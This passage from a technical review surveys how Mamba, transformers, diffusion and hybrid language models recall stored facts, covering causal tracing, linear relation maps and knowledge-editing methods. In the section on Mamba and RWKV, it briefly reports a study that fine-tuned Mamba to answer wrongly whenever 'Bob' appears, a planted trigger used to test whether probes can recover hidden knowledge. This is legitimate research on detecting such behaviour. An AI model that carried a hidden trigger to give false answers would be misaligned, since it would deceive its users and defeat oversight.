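Both experiments change only activations, so they test what information the channels carry rather than what the weights store. When Endy and colleagues cut the slow third of the channels between the subject and the last token, they removed something the model needed to answer. They note that their method does not show what information passes through a connection, so the removed information could be the sport or only Jordan's identity.

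Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* that channels can be essential to an answer without storing any of it. They gave Falcon-Mamba 7B lists of made-up statements, such as "Mike likes Todd. Henry likes Victor.", and then asked it to complete "Mike likes", which it could do by copying the answer from the prompt.

Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that hold early information by multiplying the actual decay factors, which depend on $\Delta$, over the whole prompt. They selected channels in which more than 70% of the state numbers kept at least 0.7 of their early content. In the three layers with the most such channels, they set the decay factors to zero at the first statement, which erases what a channel held up to that point. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, but it stayed mostly intact when they did the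 same to an equal number of random channels. The effect also appeared in Mamba-1.4B, although it was weaker for lists of 32 statements, probably because that model already had trouble remembering the first one.

This experiment has a random control, which the knockout by thirds lacks. Both support the view that slow channels are the part of Mamba that retains information from early tokens, and together they are good evidence that these channels carry the subject's information to the end of a factual prompt. The perplexity results add little evidence for this, because the recurrent block is part of Mamba's only route between tokens. Disturbing much of its output should therefore hurt factual predictions even if every fact is stored in $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$.

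Whether the recurrence's own weights hold facts is a separate question. ROME could also edit the matrix that computes $B$, $C$ and part of $\Delta$, but Sen Sharma and colleagues edited only the three projections. As with $W_o$, a successful edit would show that the matrix can hold a fact, but not that training had stored one there.

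## Approximating recall with a linear map

Patching and knockout show where in Mamba a fact matters, but not how the model gets from a state that represents Michael Jordan to the word "basketball". Though dozens of nonlinear blocks lie between the two, for some relations a single matrix and vector can approximate all of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found this in transformers, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, using a method called linear relation embedding (LRE). Sen Sharma and colleagues applied the method to Mamba.

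### Building the map

For a relation $r$, such as an athlete's sport, and a given layer, let $\mathbf{s}$ be the residual state at the last subject token after that layer (not the Conv+SSM output $s_i$). Let $F(\mathbf{s}, r)$ be the final residual state at the prompt-last token, from which the model predicts the answer. $F$ covers everything the model computes between these two states.

The Jacobian of $F$ is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the output changes with one number in $\mathbf{s}$. In Mamba-2.8b, the matrix is 2,560 × 2,560. Near one example subject $\mathbf{s}_0$ with Jacobian $J_0$, a first-order approximation gives

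$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_0, r) + J_0(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0) = J_0\,\mathbf{s} + \big(F(\mathbf{s}_0, r) - J_0\,\mathbf{s}_0\big)$$

This holds only near $\mathbf{s}_0$. To get one map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues average both parts over a few example subjects:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F(\mathbf{s}_i, r) - J_i\,\mathbf{s}_i\big)$$

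The final map, as Sen Sharma and colleagues write it, is

$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J_\rho\,\mathbf{s} + b$$

where $\beta$ is a scale and $\rho$ is the rank to which they reduce $J$. A handful of examples is enough because each one supplies a complete matrix taken from the model's own computation. Hernandez and colleagues used eight and found that the scores levelled off after about five. An ordinary linear regression on eight subject-object pairs did worse.

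The main score is faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. It compares only the first token of the answer.

### Scale and layer

The scale $\beta$ corrects for a Jacobian that underestimates how much $F$ changes between subjects. Suppose, in one dimension, that $F(\mathbf{s}) = \tanh(\mathbf{s})$ and the example subjects lie at −1 and 1. The slope at both points is 0.42, so the map predicts a rise of 0.84 between them. The true rise is 1.52, because the function is steeper in the middle, and $\beta = 1.8$ would correct the estimate. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that the true change between two subjects was about 2.5 times the estimate for an athlete's sport and 4.2 times for a country's capital. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2.25 increased the average faithfulness over all 47 relations from 0.43 to 0.59.

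How well the map works depends on which layer's representation of the subject it takes as input. A map from the subject's raw embedding usually does badly because the early layers have not yet added the subject's attributes. A map from a very late layer also fails. For an athlete's sport in GPT-J, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17, and then its faithfulness dropped sharply.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers erase information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. As support, they show that faithfulness keeps rising in later layers when they remove the relation from the prompt, so that the answer directly follows the name. But this change also makes the last subject token the last token of the prompt, whose state affects the prediction through the final layer. So the result also fits a simpler explanation, that when the relation is present, the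 model has already moved what it needs from the name to the end of the prompt by the late layers.

The simpler explanation applies to Mamba, where the answer stops depending on the state at "Jordan" around layer 46. Above that layer, $J$ should be close to zero, and the map would return $b$ for every athlete. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore stopped their search at layer 48.

### Running the map backwards

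A faithful map could merely correlate with the model's answers. The second score, causality, tests whether the model responds to the directions that the map picks out. To change Jordan's sport to soccer, the experimenter:

1. records the output state $o$ for Jordan and the output state $o^*$ for Pelé on the same kind of prompt;
2. computes the change to the subject state that the map associates with this difference, $\Delta\mathbf{s} = J_\rho^{\dagger}(o^* - o)$, where $J_\rho^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank inverse;
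3. adds $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to Jordan's state and lets the model finish. The edit succeeds if the top prediction is now "soccer".

The rank matters mostly in the second step. Suppose $J$ stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, and the output difference contains an error of 0.1 along each. Inverting the full matrix turns those errors into 0.01 and 10, so the error is 1,000 times larger along the direction that barely affects the output. Dropping the weak directions avoids this, but dropping too many removes useful ones. In GPT-J, causality began to fall once the rank passed 256, while faithfulness stayed level.

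The causality test is easier to pass than the faithfulness test. In GPT-J, causality averaged 0.81 and faithfulness averaged 0.59. For causality, the map only has to provide a direction that changes the model's answer as intended, and the model does the rest of the computation. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore compare Mamba and Pythia on faithfulness.

### Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b

Sen Sharma and colleagues built a linear map from five examples for each of the 26 factual relations in RELATIONS, choosing the scale, rank and layer by grid search. In Mamba-2.8b, 10 of the 26 maps were more than 50% faithful, compared with 11 in Pythia-2.8b. Both models did badly on relations with many possible answers. In GPT-J, 13 maps were more than 50% faithful, counting from the scores that Hernandez and colleagues list.

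A difference of one relation means little. The dataset's capital-city relation has only 24 countries, so at most 19 remain for testing after five examples are set aside. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points at that size, so the relation could fall above or below the 50% threshold by chance. The totals also don't show whether the two models succeed on the same relations.

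Random guessing scores higher when a relation has fewer possible answers, so Sen Sharma and colleagues plot a random-choice baseline for each relation. The figures below are for GPT-J, and each baseline is one divided by the number of possible answers.

| Relation | Possible answers | Random choice | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 20% | 76% | 94% |
| Landmark's continent | 5 | 20% | 56% | 91% |
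| Country's capital | 24 | 4% | 88% | 99% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 3% | 65% | 87% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.6% | 21% | 49% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.3% | 6% | 31% |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.1% | 7% | 28% |

Capitals are the most convincing case, because every country has a different one and the linear map still scores 88%. The score for continents is much less impressive given the 20% baseline.

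Random choice is also too weak a baseline when one answer dominates. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested native language on 100 people from the same dataset, and their model answered "French" for at least 65 of them. A map that always returned "French" would have been about 65% faithful on that sample, which is GPT-J's score on the full relation. The match is partly luck, since the model and sample differ, but beating a random-choice baseline of 3% doesn't rule out a map that always gives the same answer.

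Setting $\beta$ to zero directly measures this effect, because the map then returns $b$ for every subject. In GPT-J, such constant maps still averaged 0.17 over the 47 relations. The same calculation would show how many of Mamba's 10 successes and Pythia's 11 depend on the subject.

The first-token rule also inflates scores. When Rohweder and colleagues asked their model where 91 people had studied, it began its answer with "University" for 54 of them. A map can match that token without any information about the person.

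### What the matrix and the bias each contribute

Rohweder and colleagues split the map into its bias $b$, which is the same for every subject, and the subject term $\beta J\,\mathbf{s}$. They swapped the subject term between relations in OLMo 3 7B, a transformer. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the capital map produced 12 correct capitals. It also produced 12 with the subject term from the largest-city map, but the bias alone produced none. So the bias seems to specify the relation, while the subject term carries information about the country that works for either relation.

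The results for athletes were similar, except that the bias alone gave the right sport for 6 of 24. The full map gave the right sport for 22.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) had reached a related conclusion in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with faithfulness around 0.65 in any combination. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and do not encode individual relations. They also compressed all 47 maps, about 788 million parameters in total, into networks with under a million. Their scores compare the map's output with the true answer instead of the model's, so they can't be compared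 directly with the Mamba figures.

Grammatical relations may behave differently from factual ones. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports about 90% faithfulness on relations between word forms, with only slightly lower faithfulness for the matrix alone than for the matrix and bias together.

If the subject term contributes so much, a map should work well whenever the subject's state already holds the attribute prominently. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with a readout that doesn't use the relation. They computed Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and measured how highly the readout ranked the model's eventual answer. Over 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B and 0.50 in Pythia 6.9B. It predicted faithfulness poorly for relations with very few answers, which did better than predicted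 because the map can succeed by elimination, and for relations with hundreds of answers, which did worse.

This evidence is correlational, but it changes how to read the Mamba result, because LRE faithfulness may reflect what the subject's state contains more than how the model extracts it. Rohweder and colleagues also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that maps are more faithful when subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b were both trained on the Pile, so they saw the same pairs equally often. For that reason alone, one would expect them to have similar scores, whatever their architectures.

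Models can also answer questions about linear relations when there is no fact to recall. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned transformers about invented entities, such as the constellation of a star called "Bolo-03459". The more linear the relation, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 across 15 relations. They suggest that linear structure makes it easy to produce a plausible object for any subject, though they did not test this causally. If so, a good linear map may partly capture the kind of answer a relation calls for.

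### When the map fails

Linear maps clearly fail to approximate how GPT-J recalls company CEOs. The model named the right CEO for 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness. They infer that the model decodes such relations nonlinearly, perhaps over several layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues likewise suggest that Mamba may represent different relations in different ways.

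However, low faithfulness can also come from the estimator. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities and compared it with the Jacobian method on four properties of sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probe predicted the model's answers about tense with scores above 0.90, while the Jacobian map failed. The two methods performed similarly only on whether a statement was true. They also found that the Jacobian map was very sensitive to $\beta$.

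*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) similarly found linear encoding of facts where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none, using probes trained with more data per relation and a different objective. The probes ranked the right object near the top of the vocabulary, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for companies (1 means the right object always came first).

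A trained probe can show that an attribute is linearly readable from the model's state, but the model may never use that information. The Jacobian, by contrast, is computed from the model's own path to the answer. So the CEO result still suggests that the model's own readout is hard to approximate with one matrix, but it is weak evidence that the company's state lacks the CEO's name. For Mamba, with only five examples per relation, either explanation is still possible.

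### Shared behaviour and shared mechanism

In both Mamba and Pythia, for roughly 40% of the factual relations tested, one affine map from the subject's state reproduces more than half of the answers. This fits the other evidence that the subject's state carries the fact through the middle layers.

The linear fit is much less informative about the intermediate steps, because $F$ runs from the chosen layer to the end of the model and so includes any further enrichment at "Jordan", the transfer to "played" and the processing in the last blocks. Two models could divide this computation quite differently and still have an equally linear $F$.

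The two architectures' equations also give different reasons for each to be nearly linear. In an attention head, once the attention weights are fixed, the output is linear in what the head reads from "Jordan". In a Mamba block, the words after the name set the later decay factors, the readout $C$ and the gate. If those words do not yet carry information about Jordan, the block only rescales what it wrote into the recurrent state at "Jordan". The writing step is less linear, because $\Delta$ and $B$ at "Jordan" also depend on Jordan. A single affine map for the whole computation would not show this difference.

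A similar division between easy and hard relations appears in models that do not predict the next word. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) examines GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, and the text encoders RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Relations between word forms were almost perfectly linear, while encyclopedic relations had much larger errors, especially where one item relates to many. GloVe has no layers that could look anything up, so some of the pattern probably comes from the relations themselves and the training text.

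Comparing scores relation by relation would be more informative than counting successes. Hernandez and colleagues did this for three transformers and found rank correlations of 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. A correlation of 0.8 between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b would fall within this range. To learn about mechanism, one would also have to split $F$ at the point where information about the subject leaves the tokens of its name, and fit a separate map to each part in both models.

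## Comparison with other architectures: does reading left to right cause the pattern?

Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b recall facts in broadly similar ways, although Mamba uses a recurrence and Pythia uses attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the shared training task, next-token prediction, explains the similarity and produces localized recall whatever the architecture. They suggest that models learn to recognise a subject at the end of its name because that is when doing so is "both possible and useful". They expect other autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, to show the same pattern.

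### The argument and its predictions

A left-to-right model can first recognise the person at "Jordan". Whatever the model adds to the state there is available to every later token, and may also help predict the next word. Training should therefore favour models that recall a person's attributes as soon as the name is complete.

The claim about what is possible follows from the order of computation, but it only rules out looking up facts before "Jordan". A model could wait until "played", when the requested attribute is clear, and look up one fact instead of many. The claim about usefulness has to explain why models don't wait, but Sen Sharma and colleagues do not test it.

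If the conjecture is right, every left-to-right model should have an early site at the end of the subject's name. A model that processes the whole prompt at once need not have one, because information from "Jordan" can reach "Michael" from the first layer, and information from "played" can reach "Jordan". The conjecture doesn't depend on which component recalls the fact, so a left-to-right model that used attention instead of MLPs would not contradict it.

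The method itself produces part of the early site. These experiments corrupt only the subject, so in the lowest layers the clean and corrupted runs differ almost only at the subject's tokens, and restoring all of those tokens there will bring back the answer in any architecture. The informative results are whether the last subject token stands out from the others, how far up the layers its effect lasts, and which components produce it.

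### Seventeen left-to-right transformers

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are smaller existing models (three Qwen and one LLaMA) that DeepSeek trained further. They sampled 100 COUNTERFACT prompts with correctly predicted objects, added noise to the subject's embeddings, and restored attention or MLP outputs.

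In most GPT and LLaMA models, the strongest effects at the last subject token came from early MLP layers, as Meng and colleagues had found. The Qwen models and the distilled models built on them also had strong effects in early attention layers. Choe and colleagues then severed the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Early layers with strong effects when restored | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs |
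|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Severing attention hardly affected the two Qwen-based models, which seems to contradict the restoration result. So Choe and colleagues ran a third test. They set the updates at the last subject token to zero in five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens at that position were related to the subject. Blocking early attention lowered this count substantially in the two Qwen-based models, while blocking early MLPs had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2 1B. They trust this test more than severing because information can travel around a severed attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

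The three results also fit a simpler account, in which early attention identifies the subject and the MLPs look up its attributes. Restoring attention recovers the subject's identity. Severing attention after restoring the residual state has little effect because that state already contains the identity. Severing the MLPs instead removes the lookup. Zeroing attention from the start leaves the MLPs without a clear subject to look up.

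Choe and colleagues tested whether Qwen's attention effect comes from names that span several tokens by rewriting the prompts to get 100 subjects of one token each. The effect remained, which counts against the idea that attention only gathers the pieces of a name. Attention could still be just copying token information, since a head can also read its own position and pass on a clean copy of a token that noise has corrupted.

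In every model Choe and colleagues tested with one-token subjects, the effect at the token right after the subject rose. They suggest that a single token gives the model too little room to accumulate knowledge, so it continues at the next one. The conjecture offers another explanation. When a left-to-right model processes "Apple", its input does not yet show whether the name is complete or will continue as "Apple Music". The next token is the first that can show this. Sorting one-token subjects by how often they begin longer names would test this explanation.

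The differences between model families have exceptions. GPT-2 Large also has strong effects in early attention, and blocking early attention in LLaMA-3.2 3B did clear damage. The researchers compared MLP width, attention head count, attention type and vocabulary size, but none explained where the effects were strongest. For example, LLaMA-3.1 8B has wider MLPs than Qwen2.5 14B, but only the Qwen model relies on early attention.

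The distillations mostly behaved like the models they started from. Eight of the 17 models descend from Qwen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations would be. The families also differ in their training text, which the study did not compare.

This evidence supports the conjecture's prediction about position. It also makes the difference between Mamba and Pythia less notable, because transformers differ from one another in how they divide early recall between components.

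Left-to-right models also work out answers in places other than the end of the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) covers questions whose answer depends on a stated time, such as who held an office in a given year. In four open-weight models, the year affected the answer by two routes. One passed through the last subject token, whose state came to reflect the year. The other went directly to the end of the prompt, where MLPs turned the year into a preference for the right object. The effects of the two routes added up, and the models used both for most questions. So models choose between facts partly at the end of the prompt, as critics of the conjecture might expect.

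### Models that process the whole prompt at once

A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by mask tokens, which stand for the unknown answer. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens together and fills in some of them, until none are left. Its attention runs in both directions, so no position is the first where it can recognise the subject.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models with left-to-right transformers of the same size and depth. They paired LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3 8B, and Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, with Qwen2.5 7B. They added noise to the subject, restored internal states, and read the answer's probability at the first of eight mask tokens.

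All four models had the early site, mainly in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, and a late site at the answer position. In the diffusion models, zeroing the MLP outputs and a gradient-based method both gave nearly the same layer profile as tracing, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.98.

The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. This might only be because they gave their answers lower probabilities, so Park and Jo compared facts to which each pair of models gave similar probabilities. For three of their nine groups, the table shows the peak share of the lost probability that restoration recovered.

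| Probability of the answer in the clean run | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models happens in the same place as in left-to-right models but is more spread out. Some of this difference may come from the method, because later words in a diffusion model that have already absorbed the noise can pass it back to the restored token, which cannot happen in a left-to-right model.

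When the experiment was repeated on three more pairs of models, the strongest effect was again at the last subject token in five of the six. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, where it was at the first subject token.

The diffusion models Dream, DiffuGPT-m and DiffuLLaMA all started from the weights of left-to-right models, so they may have inherited the early site. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained LLaDA, which leaves LLaDA as the only independent test. Its early site is weaker than Dream's in all nine groups, as one would expect if left-to-right training strengthens the site but is not necessary for it.

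### The relation reaches the subject early

Park and Jo's result shows where the lookup happens but not what the model looks up. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied this in LLaDA and Dream. They hid the subject with mask tokens, which appear throughout these models' training, rather than with noise. They then restored states at the subject's tokens.

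In LLaDA, restoring layers 0 to 8 recovered 94% of the lost probability. Restoring only the attention output of layer 0 and the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 also recovered 94%, while the attention output alone recovered 24% and the MLPs alone recovered 78%. To find out what layer 0 contributes, the researchers limited which tokens the subject could attend to in that layer. 84% of the layer's effect remained when the subject could attend only to the words that state the relation, and 21% remained when it could attend only to other parts of the subject.

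They conclude that the first layer mixes the relation's wording into the subject's state, and that the early MLPs then use the mixture to look up the fact. The 84% figure is for a layer that on its own recovers only about a quarter of the lost probability, and it has a fairly wide margin of error. A separate retrieval test gives better support. Guo and colleagues used the state at an entity's position to pick the right one of four stored statements about that entity. After they subtracted what layer 0 had brought in from the relation words, accuracy in choosing among the four fell to chance, but they could still identify the right entity every time.

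The same steps also took place at the object's tokens when the prompt gave the object and hid the subject.

A left-to-right model cannot select the attribute at the subject's name when the relation comes after the name, so it has to select it later. Reading order therefore clearly affects what the state at the subject contains, even if the lookup happens in a similar place.

After that, the diffusion models look more like Mamba. In LLaDA, the subject's tokens have a strong effect until about layer 25 of 32, and the main effect shifts to the answer position between layers 25 and 28. A similar shift happens in Mamba-2.8b about 70% of the way through its layers.

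Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) disagree with Park and Jo. They report in *TimeROME-DLM* that the site at a particular token disappears in diffusion models, and they find the strongest effects in the residual state at layers 8 to 19 of LLaDA, in the early-to-middle steps of filling in the answer. But they restore all the subject's tokens together, so their maps compare layers and steps, not tokens, and can't show whether the last subject token stands out. The maps also average over only eight facts. Park and Jo's comparison is the better evidence on whether the last subject token stands out.

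### Editing diffusion models

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to the diffusion models by adding mask tokens to the prompt wherever the method computes a key or a value. They made 500 COUNTERFACT edits at once and required the model to generate the new answer, a stricter test than the usual comparison of two probabilities. LLaDA generated it for 91% of the edits and Dream for 97%, against 99% for LLaMA-3 and 100% for Qwen2.5. The last subject token was the best place to edit in the diffusion models too.

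Nearly all the answers in COUNTERFACT are one token long, which hides a serious weakness. On 200 facts for each answer length from another dataset, KAMEL, the results were:

| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

The method chooses the edit's value while every token of the answer is masked. During generation, however, the model fills in one token and then predicts the rest from a partly completed answer, a case the method doesn't prepare the edit for. For example, LLaDA would produce "dance" instead of the intended "trance", getting the second half right and the first half wrong.

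When Park and Jo also used partly completed answers in choosing the value, LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% and Dream's from 34% to 80%. The corrected method also used more optimisation steps, but those steps alone raised LLaDA's rate only to 39%. So the failure comes mostly from how the model produces the answer and does not suggest that the edit was in the wrong place.

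Paraphrases were a separate problem, with LLaDA giving the new answer to only 56% of them and Dream to 51%. The mechanism Guo and colleagues describe would explain this, because changing the relation's wording changes the key. Their method, Multi-View Edit, averages the key over versions of the statement with parts of the relation masked, and finds one value that works for all of them. Compared with a matched edit without these versions, it raised the paraphrase score from 72% to 99% in Dream but only from 54% to 68% in LLaDA. Wording therefore seems to account for most of the problem in Dream and less of it in LLaDA.

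They also tested reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject. An ordinary edit left the scores unchanged, at about 22% in LLaDA and 20% in Dream. Adding a second edit at the object's tokens, along with the masked versions, raised them to 63% and 84%. The difference comes from the share $\alpha$ of the edit that a key receives, the quantity from ROME's derivation. On reversed questions in LLaDA, $\alpha$ averaged 0.08 with the ordinary edit and 0.61 with the full method. It stayed at 0.03 for prompts about other subjects.

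Even a model that reads in both directions stores an edit in only one direction unless the editor writes it in both. Bidirectional attention makes the reverse lookup possible, but the editor still has to attach the edit to the key that the reversed question produces.

Yao and colleagues report much worse results when they transfer ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to diffusion models. The edits either badly damaged the model or did nothing. By default, their edits set the new answer to "I don't know.", which is several tokens long, so the weakness that Park and Jo describe may have affected their results. Their alternative method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a correction to the residual state at every step.

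### Other tools on Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three transformer interpretability methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model. Most of the methods worked, but they did not trace or edit facts.

- **Steering vectors.** They averaged the difference in the residual state between examples with and without a behaviour, and added the result during generation. The largest change in a behaviour's probability was about 0.15 in Mamba-2.8b and 0.2 in a comparable transformer. They could also steer a model through its recurrent state, but combining both kinds of steering gave less than the sum of the two.
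- **The tuned lens.** They trained one affine map per layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's residual state. As in transformers, the predictions got steadily better with depth.
- **Probes for hidden knowledge.** They fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes that they had trained on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the right answers.

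Paulo and colleagues note that the tuned lens requires only one architectural feature, residual layers that normalise their input. The idea for the lens came partly from work on image classifiers, where simple probes can also extract predictions from middle layers. Those classifiers do not read from left to right, so gradual refinement through the layers doesn't need an autoregressive task, although this doesn't show which token a language model uses for recall.

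### Hybrids

Models that mix recurrent layers with attention would be a useful test, because many of them also have separate MLPs, but the 2026 work on them mainly concerns information supplied in the prompt. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 a short dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of its values. The recurrent layers, which are Mamba-2 layers in Granite 4.0, determined which entry to look up, and an attention layer retrieved it.

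One of their measurements bears more directly on stored knowledge. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn, its ability to use the dictionary appeared suddenly at one attention layer, while its scores on six general benchmarks rose gradually. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its dictionary performance but only 47% of its benchmark performance. The benchmarks also test reasoning, so this result only suggests that stored knowledge takes more layers to become usable. It doesn't show where any fact is stored.

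Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar division of labour in two-step questions. If a story states that Alice has the ball and that Alice is in the garden, the recurrent layers carry "Alice" forward and attention uses it to find "garden". In some hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also look up an answer in their own memory. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports tests of how three hybrids retrieve information from the prompt. Nearly half of the predictions from two of them fitted none of the paper's three proposed mechanisms.

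As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have traced or edited stored facts in a hybrid or in RWKV. Granite 4.0 would be a good place to start. Restoring its MLP outputs and its Mamba-2 outputs separately at the last subject token would show whether recall moves into the MLPs when a Mamba-based model has them.

### What else could produce the early site

The evidence is consistent with only a weaker form of the conjecture. The left-to-right models that researchers have traced generally show the early site at the subject, but so does LLaDA, so a model can develop the site without left-to-right training. If something else produces the site in LLaDA, it could also do so in Mamba and Pythia.

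The training text may cause the pattern. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b were both trained on the Pile, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the task. The site also appears in models trained on other collections, so identical text is not required. But all of these collections contain names whose words come in a fixed order, usually with facts about the person or place nearby. A model of any architecture might learn from such text to gather information about a name at its last word.

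The residual design is another possible cause. Every layer adds to the same residual state, so a model can easily build up information about the subject early and use it late. This could explain why there is an early and a late stage, but not why the early stage occurs at the last token of a name instead of the first.

A model trained to read from right to left would distinguish between these explanations better than another diffusion model. It would reach "Jordan" before "Michael", so the name would be complete only at "Michael". If the conjecture is right, the early site should move to "Michael". If the site depends on the text or the residual design, it should stay at "Jordan", because a right-to-left model could learn from the same text with the same layers.
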